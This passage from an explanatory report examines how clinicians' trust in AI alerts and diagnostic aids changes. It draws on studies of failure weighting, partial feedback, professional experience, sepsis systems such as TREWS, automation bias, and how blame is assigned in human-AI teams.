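long-run trust = r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. More experience makes this nurse's trust steadier but doesn't calibrate it, because trust would settle at the true 90% only if successes and failures had equal weight.

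If failures weigh three times as much as successes, the perceived odds that an alert is right eventually fall to a third of the true odds, so 9:1 becomes 3:1. The sepsis alerts in the worked example are right 25% of the time, which is odds of 1:3. The nurse's perceived odds fall to 1:9, meaning the nurse eventually believes that only 10% of the alerts are right. Checking an alert would then seem worthwhile only if the benefit-to-burden ratio were above nine, when the true threshold is three.

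### Do people give failures too much weight?

If trust changes more after a failure than after a success, that does not prove that people overreact to failures. Even when it weights successes and failures equally, the Beta model predicts that a failure will lower trust of 0.8 by four times as much as a success would raise it. If an aid is right 80% of the time, trust has to change this way to stay accurate. The aid succeeds four times for every failure, so trust would drift upwards if the gains and losses were the same size.

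The three-to-one ratio in the picture experiment is therefore about what an unbiased person would show with aids that are right 70% to 90% of the time. The final trust ratings are better evidence of overreaction to failures, because they were lower than the aids' reliability. If trust had settled by the 40th trial and the scale can be read as a probability, those ratings imply that people gave failures 1.4 to 2 times as much weight as successes.

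Guo and Yang estimated the weights directly from 39 people who each completed 100 trials. Participants steered simulated drones while an imperfect detector indicated whether the drones' images contained a threat. For most participants, the detector's failures had more weight than its successes. Given a person's first 10 trust ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 and 14 for two earlier models.

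A larger experiment found that many people don't follow this pattern. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 people a similar task with a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They divided participants into three groups by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it.

| Group | People | Success weight | Failure weight |
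|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the model | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators, whose trust swung widely | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

On average, participants gave failures more weight than successes, but almost entirely because of the disbelievers. The largest group, the Bayesian decision makers, gave successes slightly more weight. Their average starting totals were large, at 232 for α and 128 for β. At their weights, this is equivalent to having already seen about 170 trials, so the experiment's 100 trials could change their trust only slowly. A few people with extreme values may have inflated these averages.

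The disbelievers checked the detector's advice against the images in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They were not significantly better at finding threats, and they did worse at the steering task, which they had to leave to check the images. Their total score was about 11% lower.

Surprise may explain why some people react more to failures and others to successes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right from the confidence it displayed. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its displayed confidence was too high for some participants and too low for others. The researchers estimated learning rates, which measure how much a person's general trust changes for a given gap between what they expected and what happened.

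| AI's displayed confidence | Learning rate after a right answer | Learning rate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Too low | 0.51 | 0.14 |

People learned more from an overconfident AI's mistakes and an underconfident AI's successes, the outcomes that revealed most about how to correct the displayed confidence. With the overconfident AI, participants correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first 10 trials and 87% in the last 10. Participants had more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to judge its answers well.

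Staff might similarly learn to discount a sepsis score that is always too high. But Li and Steyvers told participants the right answer immediately after every judgment, and they note that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing.

### Learning from only some outcomes

The Beta model also assumes that people find out at once whether the system was right. Hospital staff usually find out more often when the system gives an alert than when it doesn't, because an alert prompts someone to examine the patient. Even if they remember everything they see, they may get a misleading impression of the system.

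In the worked example of 1,000 patients, the system's apparent reliability depends on which outcomes staff discover.

| Outcomes that staff discover | Right | Total | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 896 | 1,000 | 90% |
| All alerts and a random tenth of silences | 118 | 215 | 55% |
| Alerts only | 32 | 128 | 25% |
| Alerts and missed cases only | 32 | 136 | 24% |

Staff who learn only from an AI's alerts learn its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. If they treat the PPV as a measure of the whole system's accuracy, they will trust the system far too little when it doesn't alert. If they also hear about every missed case but never about the cases where it was right not to alert, it will seem to be wrong every time it doesn't alert.

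Chung and Yang's detectors differed much more in PPV than in accuracy. The least accurate detector was right in 62% of trials and the most accurate in 70%, but only 8 of the first detector's 44 alerts were correct (18%), compared with 40 of the second's 60 (67%). Participants also received feedback after trials without an alert. If they had learned only from alerts, the two detectors would have seemed very different to them.

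*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which people who learned the outcome of each prediction tended to give the AI's advice more weight the next time, but less after a bad experience. People without this feedback showed neither pattern. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

What hospital staff learn about an alert system also depends on whether they check its alerts. Suppose the benefit of checking a true sepsis alert is four times the burden of checking a false one. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 20% of alerts are right, and in the worked example 25% are. After 16 alerts, 4 of them right, a nurse with the illustrative starting totals and weights has an α of 10 and a β of 40, so trust is exactly 0.20. One more false alarm lowers trust below the threshold. A nurse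 who then stops checking will learn whether later alerts were right only if the patients become obviously ill or a colleague mentions them, so the mistaken belief that checking isn't worthwhile may last.

A nurse may also keep trusting the AI's silence too much, because the errors it misses may never come to light, just as a pharmacist may never hear about a wrongly approved bottle. Trusting alerts too much is easier to correct because the nurse keeps checking them.

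### Errors on easy cases

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, but some failures seem worse than others. People may conclude that an AI is incompetent if it makes a mistake they would easily have avoided. In experiments where people searched for targets with an automated aid, the aid's errors on easy targets undermined their trust.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found less support for this idea. They showed 577 US adults an AI's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The AI failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

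The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than errors on hard ones did, and this difference was statistically significant.

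The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people estimated that an AI was less accurate if it had failed on easy tasks. Estimates and ratings measure attitudes toward an AI, whereas bidding means relying on it with money at stake. A participant could think less of the AI and still expect it to earn the reward often enough to justify the same bid.

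The tasks also differed. People who search for targets themselves can see that they would have done better than the aid. Participants in the diagram experiment only watched the AI's attempts and then saw a summary that included its error rate, so they had less need to infer its reliability from the kind of mistake it made.

A mistake on an easy case should lower trust in the whole system only if the same cases are hard for people and for the AI. That is often a reasonable assumption about a colleague, but AI systems can fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones. A sepsis model that raises an alert for an obviously healthy patient because of a mistyped temperature may still be good at detecting subtle cases. The false alert is better evidence of how the model handles bad data than of how well it diagnoses difficult cases.

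### Severe, early and late errors

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing and seriousness of a false alarm affect trust. The 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

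Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. One participant said of the AI, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, where the imagined consequences were worse.

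The evidence on severity is stronger than the evidence on timing. Averaged over both levels of severity, trust was 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last. In the military setting, Freel and colleagues list significant differences only between a severe final error and either minor errors or no error, and none between a severe final error and a severe error at the start. When they left out the groups that saw no error, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant.

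If late errors lower trust more, the Beta model is incomplete. It counts successes and failures but ignores their order, so 13 successes and one failure give the same predicted trust wherever the failure falls. People who remember recent outcomes better would trust the AI less if the failure came last. They would also recover from an early failure faster than the model predicts.

A failure at the start can still have lasting effects. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 88 engineering students to manage a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. Two groups of 22 received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. One group had also received a wrong diagnosis at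 the beginning.

The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It never reached the level of the group without an early failure. When the aid failed again at the end, their trust fell less than the first time. The Beta model also predicts a smaller second fall, because the students had more experience by then. The slow recovery suggests they gave the first failure a lot of weight. If their trust was equivalent to 0.8 beforehand, that failure weighed about as much as five successes.

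This result is compatible with that of Freel and colleagues, who measured trust only once. Participants who saw an error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications, over which their trust could recover before they rated it, while those who saw the error on the last image saw none after it. Manzey and colleagues asked for ratings before each half-hour block and again at the end, so they could observe both the fall and the recovery. In their experiment, too, a first failure at the end left trust slightly below its initial level, despite the 20 correct diagnoses before it.

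Experiments with robots suggest that a second failure damages trust less than the first only if the two failures are similar. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which trust fell most after the first failure, and suggests that people adapt more easily to repeated failures of the same kind than to varied ones. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), the average trust of 30 people rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered materials successfully, then dropped to 57.0 when it failed. A later failure in a different task caused a slightly larger drop. The robot apologised and showed a sad face after failing, which may have influenced the later ratings.

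A failure's effect on how thoroughly people check an aid may matter more for safety than its effect on trust. In the life-support experiment, students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference lasted the whole session, even as trust recovered among the students who had experienced the failure.

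The early failure also made students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end. Two other groups had followed the same plan with 5 correct diagnoses instead of 20. Across all four groups, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one (5%). Receiving 20 correct diagnoses beforehand rather than 5 made no clear difference.

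Checking did not always help: of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the readings that contradicted it, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that they had warned all the students to check every diagnosis. Experiencing a failure apparently had an effect that the warning alone did not, although a two-hour session cannot show whether that effect would last through months of mostly correct advice.

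## What professional experience does to trust in alerts

Unlike the engineering students in the life-support experiment, hospital staff do not all begin with the same training. A senior doctor may be new to a sepsis alert that a junior nurse has used for a year, and neither may know how a machine learning model works. "Experience" can mean skill in the job, time spent with a particular AI or knowledge of AI in general, and each can affect trust differently.

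### Skill, familiarity and knowledge of AI

Professional skill can lower trust because skilled people need less help and notice more of the AI's mistakes. It can also raise trust, for instance when a doctor recognises early signs of sepsis and can tell that an alert is correct before any test confirms it.

Working with an AI over time lets people learn how reliable it is, which should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one. This experience can also make people careless. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, points out that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make.

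General knowledge of AI can also raise or lower trust. A doctor who knows that language models can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis has a reason to check a model's answer, while a doctor who has taken a course on writing good prompts may feel more confident in the answer.

Higher or lower trust does not improve decisions by itself. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. A doctor who follows 90% of the advice, whether right or wrong, will accept 72 right recommendations and reject 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct responses. If experience makes the doctor more sceptical of all advice, and he or she follows only half of it, the total falls to 50. If experience instead helps the doctor recognise bad advice, and he or she follows 90% of the right recommendations but only 30% of the wrong ones, the total rises to 86.

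The sceptical doctor has become less willing to use the AI, while the last doctor has learned to tell right advice from wrong. To distinguish these changes, researchers need to know how people respond to both kinds of advice.

### Experts and non-experts reading X-rays

An early experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and advice that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

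The first two rows of the table follow from the paper's other figures.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong both times after wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right both times after wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors after both right and wrong advice. But their accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower after wrong advice than after right advice, similar to the gap of about 38 points for the other doctors. Skill therefore improved diagnoses without clearly reducing the influence of the advice. Every doctor received advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of each gap came from wrong advice misleading doctors and how much came from right advice helping them.

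The radiologists distinguished right advice from wrong more clearly in their ratings than in their diagnoses. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no clear effect on either group's diagnoses. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists would have concluded that they distrusted the AI, although they relied on its advice as much as on a colleague's.

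Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they were wrong both times they received wrong advice. None of the personal characteristics measured in the study predicted which doctors were susceptible, and chance may be the reason. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right each time, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice, close to the 28% observed for each group in the experiment. Two cases are too few to identify doctors who are especially easy to mislead.

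The experiment also measured attitudes before ChatGPT existed. In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Radiologists no longer rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, and they were more confident in their diagnoses when it had that label. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

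Doctors who said they knew more about AI also made more accurate diagnoses in the follow-up. But all the advice was right, so a doctor could have scored perfectly by accepting every recommendation. The result does not show whether these doctors were better at judging advice or more willing to take it.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides stronger evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A simulated AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

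| Radiologists' experience | Right rating after right suggestion | Right rating after wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating when it was wrong. They may have been better at spotting bad suggestions. They may also have paid less attention to all suggestions, because a radiologist who can rate 80% of mammograms correctly without the AI would lose little by ignoring it. Even so, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

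### Dermatologists' trust and reliance

Job skill is hard to measure, so researchers often use years of experience instead. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years in the field. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and could adjust each rating after seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers described the AI as 80% accurate and had it give wrong estimates for 5 of the 24 images.

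The study measured reliance by how the dermatologists' answers changed, and it measured trust with a questionnaire after the task. The most informative cases are those where the dermatologist and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Dermatologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 10.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 14.4% |

The dermatologists rarely changed their answers, and they were no better at accepting corrections than at resisting mistakes. The scoring may explain part of the difference between the two rates. Answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist could lose a right answer by moving the slider from 65 to 60, but one who started at 30 had to move it to at least 61 to correct a wrong answer.

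Overall, the AI raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 64.9%. Dermatologists who adopted every recommendation would have been right on 79% of the images.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their mistakes but also abandoned more right answers. More experienced dermatologists tended to trust it less, and through this lower trust, 20 more years of experience went with a fall of about 2 percentage points in both kinds of switch. Experience therefore seems to have made dermatologists slightly less willing to follow the AI, without helping them choose when to follow it. But Küper and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, so some dermatologists may have reported low trust because they had already decided against the advice.

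The more experienced dermatologists had little reason to be more sceptical of the advice in this task. Before seeing it, those with more than five years of experience were right on 64.1% of the images, compared with 63.5% for the rest. Experience may matter more in a clinic, where dermatologists can examine the skin and ask how a lesion has changed.

Interest in technology and confidence in using it had no clear effect on trust or reliance. This result doesn't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will accept an AI's advice too readily, though interest and confidence are not the same as knowing how AI works.

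### Clinicians' use of TREWS

Time spent with a particular AI is easier to study in a working hospital. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examined two years of alerts from the TREWS sepsis system at five hospitals. TREWS marked a patient with an icon in the electronic record, without interrupting anyone's work. A nurse could screen the alert and pass it on, and a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant could then record whether the patient had sepsis. The researchers counted only these judgments, so the figures do not compare nurses' responses with doctors'.

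Clinicians recorded a judgment for 89% of the 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours, although the software did not require them to answer. By comparison, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The two systems differ in many ways besides accuracy, including how they fit into clinicians' work.

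The TREWS clinicians did not simply agree with the alerts. Henry and colleagues later used the records to identify which patients had had sepsis. The following results are based on their figures.

| Patient | Alerts judged | Confirmed as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 7,603 | 71% |
| Did not have sepsis | 20,640 | 25% |

Clinicians were nearly three times as likely to confirm a correct alert as an incorrect one. The table probably overstates how well they told the two apart, because the criteria for sepsis included orders that suggest a doctor suspected infection. A doctor who confirmed an alert and then ordered tests or antibiotics could therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having had sepsis.

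The researchers studied what affected responses to alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis for whom no one had ordered antibiotics before the alert. Clinicians who had judged another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days were 1.22 times as likely to respond within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Emergency department clinicians were also 1.22 times as likely to respond as those on other wards. Clinicians were about 6% less likely to respond when their unit had had many recent alerts. Emergency clinicians and recent users were also less likely to dismiss a correct alert.

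Clinicians who recently used TREWS could be more likely to respond to its alerts even if using it did not change their trust. Suppose half the clinicians like the system and answer 90% of alerts, while the other half answer 60%, and neither group changes. Among those who answered their last alert, 60% like the system, so as a group they answer the next one 78% of the time. Among those who did not, only 20% like it, so they answer the next one 66% of the time. Clinicians who answered their last alert are then 1.18 times as likely to answer the next, which is close to the ratio in the hospitals.

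Differences between the emergency department and other wards could also matter. Henry and colleagues note that emergency clinicians see more alerts, use the electronic record more continuously, know less about each patient and work under stricter sepsis rules. To separate the effects of these differences from those of learning, researchers could follow each clinician from the first alert onwards or randomly assign some to practise with the system first.

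Even if earlier use were proven to have an effect, we would not know whether it improved judgment, because the analysis covered only patients with sepsis. If recent users confirmed more correct alerts, they may have become better at recognising sepsis or just more inclined to agree with TREWS. Their rate of confirming false alarms would help show which, but the study did not break that rate down by earlier use. Two of the researchers and their university also have a commercial interest, as they are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with the company Bayesian Health.

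Clinicians' accounts suggest that using TREWS mattered more to them than understanding it. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, researchers interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed that TREWS checked each value against a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They said they learned how it behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients. Some said that if they had once dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis, they might act on a later alert before symptoms appeared.

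Misunderstanding how the system works may do little harm when its alerts come with visible symptoms. At this hospital, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so staff could examine the patient and judge for themselves. If it alerted earlier, a doctor who thought it used fixed limits might dismiss a correct alert because no single value looked abnormal.

### Nurses' and prescribers' trust in a deterioration model

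Nurses and doctors have different skills and see different parts of a patient's care, so they might judge an AI differently. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who had used a model called CONCERN for one to six months. CONCERN predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate and shows the risk as a green, yellow or red circle. It relies on nurses' records, including what they write in their notes and how often they measure vital signs, because nurses tend to document more when they are worried.

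The two groups described their trust in largely similar ways. Both judged CONCERN mainly by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient. Some clinicians said a disagreement lowered their trust, while others treated the prediction as one of many pieces of information and saw no harm in an occasional error. Nobody asked for a measure of the model's accuracy until the interviewer raised the subject.

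Whether a person agrees with an AI is a useful test of the AI only if the person's own judgment is good. Suppose two AIs predict whether patients will deteriorate, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are unrelated to a clinician's. A clinician who is right 90% of the time will agree with the better AI in 74% of cases and the worse one in 58%. A clinician who is right 60% of the time will agree with them in 56% and 52% of cases, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. Job skill can therefore help people judge an AI as a whole, as well as its individual alerts.

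With CONCERN, however, even a skilled nurse's agreement with an alert is weak evidence that the alert is right. A worried nurse measures vital signs more often, the model treats the extra measurements as a sign of risk, and the circle turns red. The nurse may take this as independent confirmation, even though their own worry helped produce it. A doctor who has not yet heard about that worry learns more from the same red circle. One doctor in the study valued the model for this reason, having been taught to be concerned whenever the nurses were.

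Only nurses wondered whether they were documenting correctly for the CONCERN model. Some had changed what they recorded, or said they would, so that the prediction would match their own impression. One nurse entered information where it seemed likely to affect the score and, when the score did not change, blamed how it had been entered. Such changes could make CONCERN less accurate, because its developers trained it on how nurses ordinarily document. The changes could also raise nurses' trust by making the predictions match what they already thought.

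The study included only 17 people from two hospitals in one health system, so it can show how clinicians reason but not how common each view is. It also did not measure whether clinicians' trust matched the model's accuracy.

### Doctors trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether doctors who had studied AI could resist its mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Automation bias means following a wrong output, or overlooking what a system did not flag, because one relies on the system instead of checking.

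The trial took place in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, and ordinary medical references. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

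| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores for those patients, they lowered scores for the other three by about 28 points on average.

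The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

The errors might have done as much damage if they had come from a source other than an AI. A doctor given a wrong laboratory result or misled by a senior colleague would also tend to reach the wrong diagnosis, but that would not be automation bias. To show that the AI itself made a difference, the trial would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human source.

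The 2021 X-ray experiment made this comparison, and it supports the objection. Wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors thought it came from a radiologist or an AI. The two experiments differ, because the X-ray advice was brief and a language model can give a long, persuasive argument. But until a trial compares the same argument from both sources, Qazi and colleagues' results are better evidence that wrong advice is harmful than that doctors trust AI too much.

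The finding is just as important for patients despite the objection, but following the planted errors doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor's trust was poorly calibrated. A doctor whose trust exactly matched ChatGPT's usual accuracy could still have followed them, since nothing in the doctor's past experience would suggest that half the recommendations were wrong.

### What experience protects against

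Professional skill protects best against wrong AI advice when people have their own evidence to compare with the AI's output. A radiologist can look at the image again, and a doctor can examine the patient. Skill protects least where experts tend to miss the same things. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where people reading X-rays often miss disease.

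Skill can also lead people to reject a correct alert when the patient does not look like a typical case, even though an alert could add most to a doctor's judgment for such patients. In the TREWS study, clinicians were 1.28 times as likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual signs of sepsis, and 1.46 times as likely when the patient was severely ill in general, which can hide those signs.

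The mammography results are the best evidence that job skill helps people tell right advice from wrong, although they could partly reflect lower reliance on all advice. Among the dermatologists, more years of experience mainly made them less willing to follow the AI. Clinicians who had used TREWS before were more willing to respond to its alerts, but nobody has shown that earlier use caused the difference or helped them recognise false alarms. No study here compared how people with and without general AI training responded to both right and wrong advice. A hospital therefore cannot assume that senior staff, regular users or staff who have taken an AI course will know which alerts to believe.

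## Who is blamed for a wrong alert, and how trust spreads through a team

Two people can learn different things from the same false alarm, however experienced they are. Suppose a sepsis alert appears because someone typed a breathing rate of 28 instead of 18. The nurse checks the patient, finds the mistake and corrects the record. The doctor, called away from another patient, learns only that the alert was wrong. The nurse blames the data entry and the doctor blames the AI, so after many such alerts they will trust the system to different degrees.

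### Trusting the model or the whole system

If 2% of the records of patients without sepsis in the worked example contain entry errors, a doctor who counts every alert learns a PPV of about 22% (32 of 145). A nurse who leaves out the about 17 alerts caused only by a wrong entry learns a PPV of 25% (32 of 128).

Both figures are correct. The doctor's 22% describes the whole system, including the people who type in the data, while the nurse's 25% describes the model when its data is right. 22% is the better estimate for deciding whether to act on an alert that nobody has checked, because a typing error may have caused the alert. Once someone has confirmed the entries, 25% is the better estimate.

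The gap is small, but it can change a decision. Suppose responding to a true alert brings 3.3 units of benefit and responding to a false one brings 1 unit of burden. Responding to all 145 unchecked alerts would then lose about 7 units overall. Responding only to the 128 with correct entries would gain about 10, before subtracting the work of checking the entries. If the nurse finds a wrong entry, the software can recalculate the score. A patient whose corrected score is below the threshold has about the same 0.9% chance of sepsis as anyone else without an alert.

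Someone deciding what to repair needs to know how the model performs on correct data. The table compares the worked example with the highly specific Giannini model, assuming the same rate of entry errors and no change in sensitivity.

| PPV | Worked example | Giannini model |
|---|---|---|
| With entry errors | 22% | 21% |
| After removing the entry errors | 25% | 35% |
| After halving the model's own false alarm rate instead | 33% | 27% |

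The two systems look almost identical to a doctor who counts only right and wrong alerts, but the hospital in the worked example should improve its model first, while the one with the Giannini model should start with its data entry.

Blaming the data can also excuse the model's own errors. If the nurse in the worked example wrongly blamed typing errors for half of the model's own 96 false alarms, 80 alerts would remain, of which 32 would be right. The nurse would then believe that the model's PPV was 40%, and would overtrust it even when the data was correct.

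### When an AI corrects an expert

Several experiments have tested whom people blame when a person and an AI work together. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues at Colorado State University asked 157 people online to play a student planning a semester's courses with a human advisor. In half the conditions, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor failed to notice at first. The advisor then found the problem in a rule book, or an AI found it, either when the advisor consulted it or while it was monitoring the session. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

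People trusted the advisor less after a mistake, even though the mistake did no lasting harm. Without an AI, average trust in the advisor was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the advisor consulted an AI, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. The AI's involvement did not significantly reduce this loss of trust, although the study could have missed a small reduction. Trust in the AI did not clearly change when it corrected a mistake.

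Although the student had chosen the invalid course, trust fell in the person who had failed to catch the error. A doctor might similarly lose trust in software that accepts an implausible breathing rate, even knowing that someone else typed it.

In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. Any errors were then revealed by a reference book, an AI that the technician consulted, or an AI that monitored the scan automatically. The AI was always right, and the final scan was always satisfactory. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, from 1 to 7, that each was trustworthy.

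| | Automatic AI, no errors | Automatic AI, errors corrected | Consulted AI, no errors | Consulted AI, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 6.18 | 5.54 | 5.37 | 5.19 |
| AI | 5.14 | 5.36 | 4.67 | 5.11 |
| Technician and AI together | 5.86 | 5.57 | 5.11 | 5.30 |

Across both experiments, with 323 participants in total, errors lowered trust in the human expert from 79.3 to 68.2 out of 100. They did not detectably change trust in the AI or in the expert and AI as a team. The medical participants rated the AI slightly higher when it had corrected errors, so the advising participants must have rated it slightly lower for the two to cancel out, but the difference between the settings was not statistically significant.

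In the medical experiment, the AI was right whether or not the expert made a mistake, confirming good scans and rejecting bad ones. Participants never saw it fail or learned how confident it was, so they had little evidence for revising their trust in it. Although they gave the AI little credit, the results do not show that people would overlook differences between a reliable AI and an unreliable one.

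Working with an AI can also affect how expert a person seems. Participants in the medical experiment rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI monitored automatically, 5.0 when the technician consulted it and 4.6 when there was no AI. In their comments, some participants suggested that consulting the AI looked like inexperience, while others described it as conscientious. In the first experiment, the way the AI was used made no clear difference to the advisor's perceived expertise, so the effect may depend on the profession.

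In these experiments, the AI was right and corrected a visible human mistake. In the case of the nurse and the doctor, a mistyped value causes a false alarm, so the AI's output is wrong and the human mistake is usually hidden. The participants were also judging a service they received rather than a colleague's work. If people lose trust in whoever appears to have made the mistake, a doctor who doesn't know about the mistyped value will trust the AI less. Neither experiment tested this prediction.

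### Responsibility when the cause is unclear

Often nobody knows whether the person or the AI caused an error. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in four studies with 1,801 participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake. The first member was always human, and the second was either a human or an AI. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the first member. Some imagined being that member, and others judged an employee.

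| Study | Mistake | Person judged | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | Self | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | Employee | 51.4 | about 65 |
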